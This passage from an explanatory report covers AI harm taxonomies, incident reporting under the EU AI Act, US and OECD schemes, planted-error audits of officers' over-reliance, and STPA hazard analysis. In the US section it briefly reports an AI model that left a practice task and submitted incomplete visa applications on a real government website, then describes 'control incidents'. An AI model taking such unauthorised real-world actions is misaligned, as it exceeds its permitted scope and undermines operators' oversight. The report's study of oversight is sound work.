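The posts also revealed harms missing from MIT's headings. Employees described managers who ordered them to use AI and left them to correct its output, a burden similar to that of the nurses who edit AI-drafted notes. Delivery drivers complained about unpredictable pay algorithms. About 8,500 posts expressed grief after a company withdrew or changed a chatbot, and these peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o. One subcategory, "absence of human recourse, appeal, and customer support", would fit the cleaner's case well.

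The taxonomy has the same weakness on reliance as several expert schemes. It places over-reliance with addiction and dependency, under psychological distress, so the benefits officer with sixty claims to close doesn't fit. This is partly because the taxonomy draws on Reddit posts. Somebody who feels addicted to a chatbot may write about it, but an officer who approves a wrong recommendation without reading it doesn't know there is a mistake to write about. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male and American, and probably include few people in the cleaner's position.

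### Why records miss harms from joint work

An incident enters the public record only if somebody notices a problem, connects it to AI and tells others. Over-reliance often goes unnoticed because the person whose job was to catch the error is the one who missed it. An academic outside Deloitte noticed the false references because anyone could read the report, but nobody outside the benefits office can read the cleaner's file. The office may hear from a few of the claimants who wrongly lose support each year, and newspapers may hear from none of them.

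Under-reliance is even harder to find. If an officer overrules a correct recommendation, the claimant sees an official's mistake and has no reason to report an AI incident.

Skill loss cannot be tied to a specific date. Researchers found the Polish endoscopists' lower detection rate only by comparing hundreds of examinations from before and after the software arrived, because no single patient's case could have shown it.

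People who notice a problem may not report it. Abercrombie and colleagues point out that, without legal duties, companies have little incentive to disclose problems that could lead to lawsuits or bad press. An officer who approved a claim without reading it has a similar reason not to mention it. Wang and colleagues add that public records may over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language stories, and seldom include failures that an organisation caught internally.

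Even a recorded case usually lacks the facts needed to classify a breakdown in the workflow. According to Wang and colleagues, neither the AI Incident Database nor the AIAAIC repository records:

- how autonomously the agent was running
- how many actions it took between the last human input and the harm
- whether there was a checkpoint
- whether anyone could undo the result
- who bore the harm.

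CSET's labels, which cover some incidents in the AI Incident Database, record whether a person could override the system, but not what the person could see or how long they had to decide. An analyst who wants to know whether the officer had access to the payslips would have to rely on a journalist having reported it.

### "Serious incidents" under the EU AI Act

Legal reporting duties could fill some of these gaps, because they don't depend on press interest. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

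- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report these incidents to national authorities. An organisation that uses such a system and identifies a serious incident must inform the provider and the authorities.

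The duty will have little practical effect until the rules for high-risk systems apply, and the EU has postponed those rules. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Forkast. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the law moved the start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services. The benefits system would belong in this group. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the rules apply from 2 August 2028. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents.

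National authorities also need time to prepare. Forkast reports that only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated theirs in June 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the European Commission's AI Office will receive some reports itself. The office alone will supervise systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission also planned to issue reporting guidance in 2026, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

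In joint work, the word "indirectly" leaves room for harm that occurs only after a person accepts a bad output. If a doctor follows a wrong diagnosis and the patient dies, the doctor's part in the death shouldn't by itself exclude the case. The cleaner's case is less certain because losing money isn't a health harm. A lawyer would probably have to show a breach of her fundamental rights or argue that rent arrears are serious harm to property.

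Several other harms fall outside the definition or fit it poorly:

- An officer who overrules a correct recommendation causes harm without any malfunction of the system.
- Fading skill isn't an incident, though a later injury might be.
- Exhaustion from checking AI output counts only if it seriously harms somebody's health and a particular incident or malfunction led to it.
- An error that an officer catches in time is a near miss, so the office needn't report it, although it would show where the system is weak.

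### New reporting schemes in the United States and at the OECD

American rules focus on the developers of advanced models. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how federal policy changed after Anthropic disclosed that a model had left a practice task and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a real government website. In October 2026 a White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and an official began designing a disclosure process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents.

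Under the guidance, a "control incident" occurs when an agent does something important that nobody told it to do, and this weakens its operator's limits on it or people's ability to oversee it. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. Unlike the EU definition of a serious incident, the guidance also covers near misses, meaning events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Developers should keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agent did and look for the root cause.

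Those logs could supply much of the information missing from public records, including the number of steps since a person was last involved. But the benefits system's mistake would not be a control incident, because the system was doing its assigned task, though badly, and the officer could still overrule it. Hoefer also notes that a candid report helps anyone who wants to sue the company, which gives developers a reason to write less.

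New York's RAISE Act requires developers of frontier models to set up reporting processes. It defines these models by the money and computing power used to train them. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that a system's autonomy, tools and setting would be better criteria, and that reporting should extend to everyone in the supply chain. That would improve reporting on joint work, because a model's developer rarely knows about an employer's quota. They also warn that no standards exist for reporting AI incidents, so the reports may be unreliable.

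In February 2025 the OECD proposed a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, intended to make incidents comparable between countries. A shared format would make national records easier to combine, but details that nobody recorded when the harm occurred would still be missing.

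## Using the categories in design and audit

An organization can use the same categories that classify harms after they occur to decide what to test before a system goes live. A category name alone doesn't define a test, however. If an auditor's checklist includes "over-reliance", the auditor still has to decide what to measure, how much is too much, and who has to act on the result.

### From a risk to a grade

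Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) argue in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* that nearly all risk taxonomies stop at naming the risk. All three work at Eticas, which sells AI audits. Their taxonomy divides ten categories into 70 subcategories, and they follow one of these, the leaking of personal information, from naming the risk to grading it.

| Step | Meaning | Privacy example |
|---|---|---|
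| Risk | A harm, described without saying how it comes about | A model reveals personal information |
| Mechanism | One way in which the risk appears | Somebody enters personal data, and the model later reveals it to another person |
| Probe | A procedure that tries to trigger the mechanism | Ask for an email address with no example, after one example of the model giving an address away, and after three |
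| Metric | What the auditor counts | The address appears in 0, 51 and 84 per cent of trials |
| Severity | The metric placed on a scale from 0 to 5 | 1, 4 and 5 |
| Grade | A letter from A to E, based on the worst severity | E |

The percentages come from DecodingTrust, a public benchmark, and were measured on GPT-4-0314, a model from 2023, so they illustrate the method but are weak evidence about current models. Reporting only the average of the three rates, 45 per cent, would leave out the most useful finding, that the model never leaked an address when asked plainly but often did so after a single example.

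The severity thresholds also reflect a moral judgement. A model reaches the top severity if it discloses data from a conversation in 60 per cent of trials, or data memorised during training in 30 per cent. Galdon Clavell and colleagues reason that a user who types in personal data has some idea of the exposure, while a person whose data was in the training set has none. Others can dispute this judgement only because the thresholds are public.

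Eticas publishes the thresholds for only this risk, describes them as a first attempt, and keeps the rest private as part of its commercial method. The paper declares this commercial interest, but outsiders can't check whether a grade of E for another risk is deserved. Grades also depend heavily on the choice of probes, because the worst result determines the grade. An auditor who had tried only the plain request would have recorded a severity of 1.

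The scheme usefully shows what nobody has tested. For example, it lists a further mechanism, in which one customer's data leaks to another, and leaves the space for its test empty.

The scheme offers much less on joint work. It puts over-reliance, automation bias, deskilling and loss of meaningful human control in a category called "Autonomy and Agency", which Eticas still classes as "emerging". The company hasn't published the category's contents or turned them into tests. It has published a group of accountability risks, covering responsibilities, decision rights and redress, but it has run the whole chain only for privacy and bias. This is probably because a privacy test needs only the model, while a test of over-reliance needs the officers, their screen and an ordinary working day. Inexperience is an unlikely reason, since Eticas has assessed more than fifty systems in twelve sectors.

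### The same chain for over-reliance

The benefits office could build such a test itself. The risk is that claimants wrongly lose support because officers accept bad recommendations. One mechanism is that officers accept a recommendation without opening the payslips. Another is that they open the payslips, notice the back pay and trust the system anyway.

For the probes, the office would copy old claims whose right answer it knows, attach a wrong recommendation to each, and put the copies in the officers' normal queue. Airport security does something similar when software adds images of weapons to X-rays of luggage.

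| Step | Plan for the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Probe | 40 copied claims in which the system has mistaken back pay for wages, spread over three months |
| Main metric | The share of the 40 errors that officers accept |
| Second metric | The share of correct recommendations that officers overrule |
| Extra record | Whether the officer opened the payslips |
| Threshold | Officers accept at most one error in five |
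| Who must act | The manager who controls the quota and the screen, within a month |

The office should set the threshold before the test, based on how much harm it will accept. The system makes about 25 mistakes a year over back pay. If the office decides that no more than five claimants a year may lose support this way, officers can accept at most 20 per cent of those mistakes. If the threshold is set after the test, anybody who needs the system to pass will be tempted to call the result acceptable.

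Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) test chatbots for the Singapore government's technology agency. In *Measuring What Matters*, they recommend that organisations with no agreed standard treat their first test results as a baseline to improve on. This is sensible when nobody can say how many rude answers are tolerable. But if officers accept 70 per cent of errors in the first test, a later result of 65 per cent would look like progress even though most of the affected claimants would still lose their money.

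Forty errors is a small sample, so the pass mark has to be stricter than the threshold. Officers who accept 20 per cent of errors in the long run would accept 8 of the 40 on average, but they might accept 5 by luck. They would accept 3 or fewer only about 3 per cent of the time, assuming each claim is independent. An office that wants to be reasonably sure its officers' long-run rate is below 20 per cent should therefore set the pass mark at 3.

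The second metric counts wrongful overrides because officers could pass the main test, which uses planted errors, by rejecting everything. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding standards for human oversight: people can take over when a system fails, detect its errors, or intervene on the bad outputs while trusting the good ones. The planted errors alone test the second standard, and adding the count of wrongful overrides comes closer to testing the third.

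The test conditions also have to resemble the job. Officers should have their usual quota of sixty claims, and errors should be rare. If one claim in ten contained a mistake, officers would soon learn to look for mistakes, so the plan is to spread the 40 copies among about 2,500 ordinary claims. Errors will still be several times more common than usual, so officers will probably do a little better in the test than in ordinary work. The office should tell staff that it plants errors, but not where, and it must remove the copies before any payment changes.

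Suppose officers accepted 28 of the 40 errors and opened the payslips in only 6 of those cases. The office has failed its test, but it knows that the main problem is that officers aren't opening the payslips. It could put the payslip line beside the system's estimate, lower the quota for a month, and plant a new set of errors to see which change helped.

The plan names a manager because officers can't change the quota or the screen. If the office used the results to discipline individual officers, the officers would learn to spot the planted claims, and the conditions that caused the errors would stay the same.

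### Harms that need several kinds of evidence

Autonomy loss can't be measured with one metric because the loss of skill, of independent judgement and of the ability to contest decisions have no common unit. A good score on one also doesn't make up for a bad score on another. A cleaner who can't phone during working hours gains nothing from an appeals desk that works well for everyone who can.

To detect a loss of skill, the office could test officers working without the system before launch and every six months afterwards, using claims of equal difficulty. It would also need a comparison group in an office without the system, because a change in workload could lower everybody's scores. It would need to compare new officers separately with earlier recruits, because a test for decline won't reveal that they never acquired a skill.

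Independent judgement is harder to test because many questions have no right answer. An auditor could give two groups the same facts, show only one group the system's opinion, and see how far their conclusions differ. A difference shows that the system influenced people, but people can change their minds for good reasons, so the auditor still has to read the reasons they give.

An accountability gap is also hard to measure with a single number, because a company can name a responsible person for every decision and still have nobody who can explain or reverse one. To test for this, an auditor might take thirty closed claims and try to find out what the officer saw, how long the officer had, who set the quota, who approved the system and who can restore the payment. A trace fails if it leads only to a named person who has no power to act.

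The auditor should also test the appeals process by submitting appeals against decisions that contain known mistakes. It is useful to record how many appeals reach someone who can change the decision, how long this takes, and how many mistakes the office corrects. Some of the testers should have little English or no internet access. After a successful appeal, the auditor should check whether the office re-examines similar claims. Under Robodebt, people won individual appeals while the government kept using the same unlawful method.

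### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

These tests assume that the office already knows what might go wrong. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for working that out. Nancy Leveson, who founded the safety approach behind it, wrote its handbook with John Thomas in 2018. According to *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), older methods looked for parts that fail, whereas STPA also looks for unsafe interactions between parts that work correctly. The slides in *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) set out four steps.

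The first step defines the purpose of the analysis by identifying the losses to prevent, the boundary of the system, and the hazards. In their 2024 guideline for applying STPA to AI, Rismani and colleagues recommend consulting the five harm types in Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy when listing losses, and listing at most ten. The benefits office might list lost housing, lost income and the loss of any way to contest a decision. If the system's boundary includes the officers, the screen, the quota and the appeals, one hazard is that a wrong decision takes effect before anyone has compared it with the payslips.

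The second step is to draw a diagram of who controls what. A controller, which can be a person, an organisation or a machine, takes actions that constrain something below it and receives feedback. For example, the manager sets the officer's quota, and the officer decides the claim. The system's place in the diagram depends on the office's rules. If officers can ignore its recommendations, the system only informs them, but if managers punish them for disagreeing, it in effect controls them. The diagram can also reveal missing feedback, such as when officers never learn which of their decisions an appeal reversed.

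In the third step, analysts take each control action and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA has four types of unsafe control action.

| Type | Example in the benefits office | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Not taken when needed | The officer doesn't overrule a recommendation that mistakes back pay for wages | The cleaner loses her rent money |
| Taken when unsafe | The officer overrules a correct recommendation to pay | A claimant loses support without any model error |
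| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The officer overrules the mistake, but after the payment date | The claimant falls into arrears although the office corrected the error |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The manager ends extra checks on back-pay claims after a quiet fortnight, while the system still misreads them | Officers begin to miss the errors again |

The first row describes over-reliance and the second under-reliance. Most of the harm taxonomies have no category for under-reliance, but it appears here because analysts have to consider both taking and not taking each action. The third type may become more important with AI agents. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) warns that errors of timing and duration could be especially hard to overcome when people and AI systems work at different speeds.

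The fourth step is to identify loss scenarios, which explain why somebody might take an unsafe action. The officer in the first row may wrongly believe that the system has read the payslips, or may know that it hasn't but lack the time to read them. Each explanation leads to a different requirement. The screen could show which documents the system used, and the software could block a decision to stop support until the officer has opened the file.

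STPA doesn't estimate how often these scenarios happen. The office could use it to choose which errors to plant, then use the planted errors to find out which scenarios are common.

### Trials of STPA on machine learning

In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) asked 30 practitioners at six companies for their first impressions of STPA and Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA). FMEA breaks a product or process into parts, lists how each could fail, and ranks the failures by multiplying scores for severity, likelihood and detection. The practitioners worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning, and many complained that they lacked a systematic process. They liked the structure of both methods, and particularly that STPA starts from people's losses.

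They also doubted that their companies would adopt either. One product manager said the processes were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". Others worried about where to draw the boundary, especially for a general-purpose model with no fixed use, and wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before trying it. They were all reacting to a description in an interview of about an hour, so their comments are better evidence of obstacles to adoption than of what the method finds.

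*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) then applied both methods to text-to-image systems. It examined how a company prepares training data, how it combines the model with other software, and how artists use the product. The analysis uncovered social and ethical hazards even though the team had little information about the model. Each method took the lead author 10 to 12 hours for each of the three stages, or 60 to 72 hours for both methods. That doesn't include the workshops with 15 artists and the interviews with eight industry experts that supplied the information.

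The 2024 study by Rismani and colleagues includes a case much closer to the benefits office. A Dutch hospital was developing a model to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in premature babies. It was running the model in the background, without letting doctors act on the warnings. For its planned use on the ward, the analysis produced twelve unsafe control actions, four for each of three relationships:

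- The doctor might fail to order a blood test, order an unnecessary one, or order it too early or too late.
- The doctor might make similar mistakes in diagnosis and treatment.
- The system might miss a sick baby, raise a false alarm, warn too late, or warn so often that doctors stop listening.

An audit of the model alone could find its accuracy acceptable and miss the danger that a doctor trusts or misreads an imperfect alarm. The diagram also helps to trace a harm to its source. A misdiagnosis might begin with missing training data, the model, or a doctor who didn't understand the alarm. The method allows for several of these causes at once, while a harm taxonomy with one field for the cause would record only one.

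Rismani and colleagues found that an update or a new use can change what an AI system can do faster than its safeguards change, a kind of scenario that traditional STPA doesn't usually consider. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to advanced models and concludes that oversight must always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy. For the benefits office, this means repeating the planted-error test after each major update.

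STPA draws every relationship as control and feedback, which leaves out much of how colleagues persuade one another or decide together. The results also depend on the analysts' values, and an analyst who leaves the quota out of the diagram won't identify problems with the quota. In the image and hospital cases, the researchers carried out the analyses themselves and didn't follow the products to see whether they caused less harm afterward. The studies show that STPA can identify plausible hazards for AI systems, but they don't show whether it finds more than an experienced team would find without it in the same time.

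### What official frameworks require

In July 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published NIST AI 600-1, a voluntary guide to the risks of generative AI. One of its twelve risk areas, "Human-AI Configuration", covers cases where people treat a system as human, rely on it too much, become emotionally entangled with it, or avoid it out of aversion to algorithms. Because it includes avoidance, it is one of the few official categories to cover a form of under-reliance. The guide suggests actions for each area but sets no acceptable error rate, so the benefits office would still have to choose its own threshold.

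The 2024 text of Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

Awareness is a weak requirement, since even physicians trained in AI did worse in the GPT-4o trial when they received flawed advice. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This check changes the procedure itself, although two hurried officers could approve the same mistake.

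Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *ComplianceAtlas*, break the oversight duty into five gaps that a company might have:

- It hasn't put its planned oversight measures fully into practice.
- Overseers have no interface that lets them understand the system and intervene.
- They can't disregard, override and reverse an output quickly enough.
- Nothing notifies them automatically when they need to act.
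- They don't know enough about what the system can do.

The list would help the benefits office, where the screen doesn't show the payslips. But an office could close all five gaps and its officers could still accept most errors, because the list doesn't measure how many errors people catch.

Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use a system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor how the system works, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. They must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them. The duty to give overseers support and authority is relevant to the quota of sixty, because an officer who has no time to open a file has neither in practice.

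Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. The rule covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The assessment must describe how the organisation will use the system, for how long and how often, who it may affect, what harm it may cause them, how people will oversee it, and what happens if the harm occurs, including the arrangements for complaints. The benefits office would have to write down how the cleaner can complain, so the missing appeal desk would be hard to overlook. The list does not require the office to test whether the officers catch errors or whether the complaints procedure works.

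Article 86, which Galdon Clavell and colleagues use as a reference point for transparency audits, gives people affected by certain decisions a separate right to ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The office would then have to answer the cleaner itself instead of sending her to the vendor, though an explanation alone wouldn't get her money back.

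Articles 14, 26 and 27 are among the high-risk rules that the EU has postponed, so they won't bind the benefits office until December 2027. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European standards bodies have missed the deadline for publishing the full set of technical standards, which should explain how to comply. An office that prepares now therefore has a list of duties but no official test of whether its oversight is good enough.

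### Better findings or more paperwork

A sceptic could argue that taxonomies mainly produce documents. An office could complete and file a twenty-item checklist while its officers go on approving sixty claims a day as before. Golpayegani and colleagues note that compliance with the AI Act requires organisations to maintain and share large volumes of information. This work takes time that the same people could spend testing the system.

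Driouich and colleagues describe how compliance questionnaires often record that a requirement is unmet without identifying the technical problem. One company may have no measure of accuracy, while another measures accuracy but has never decided what level is acceptable. Both may give similar answers, although the first needs a metric and the second needs a threshold.

Their remedy is software that reads the answers and assigns a specific type of gap. On 41 questionnaire items from nine AI systems, it scored 0.831 on F1, a measure that combines the share of reported gaps that are real with the share of real gaps that are reported. The best alternative scored 0.533. Two experts supplied the correct answers using the same taxonomy as the software, so the result shows that the software can apply the categories much as experts do, but not whether any company fixed its gaps. The software also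 relies on what organisations write about themselves, so it can miss a gap if, for example, an office mistakenly believes that its officers review every claim.

The best example of a taxonomy affecting a product comes from the Singapore agency. Goh and colleagues drew up three main categories of risk for government chatbots: undesirable content, specialised advice and political content. They split a category only where the parts needed different remedies, which is a good way to keep a list short. They wrote 1,600 basic test prompts, developed 33,600 harder ones from them, and tried these on two chatbots before release. They report that the tests revealed risks early enough for the developers to address them.

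This is encouraging, but the paper gives no figures from before and after the repairs. The tests covered what the chatbots wrote, not what people did with the answers, so they would not have detected over-reliance. It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the taxonomy, since 35,200 hostile prompts would probably have exposed problems with almost any set of categories.

An experiment could distinguish between the two. Researchers could give several teams the same decision-support tool with known hazards built in, some in the model and some in the workflow. Half the teams would get a taxonomy, and all would have the same number of hours. The researchers would count the hazards each team found, then return six months later and count how many it had fixed. If the paperwork objection is right, the teams with a taxonomy would write longer reports than the others but fix about the same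 number of hazards.
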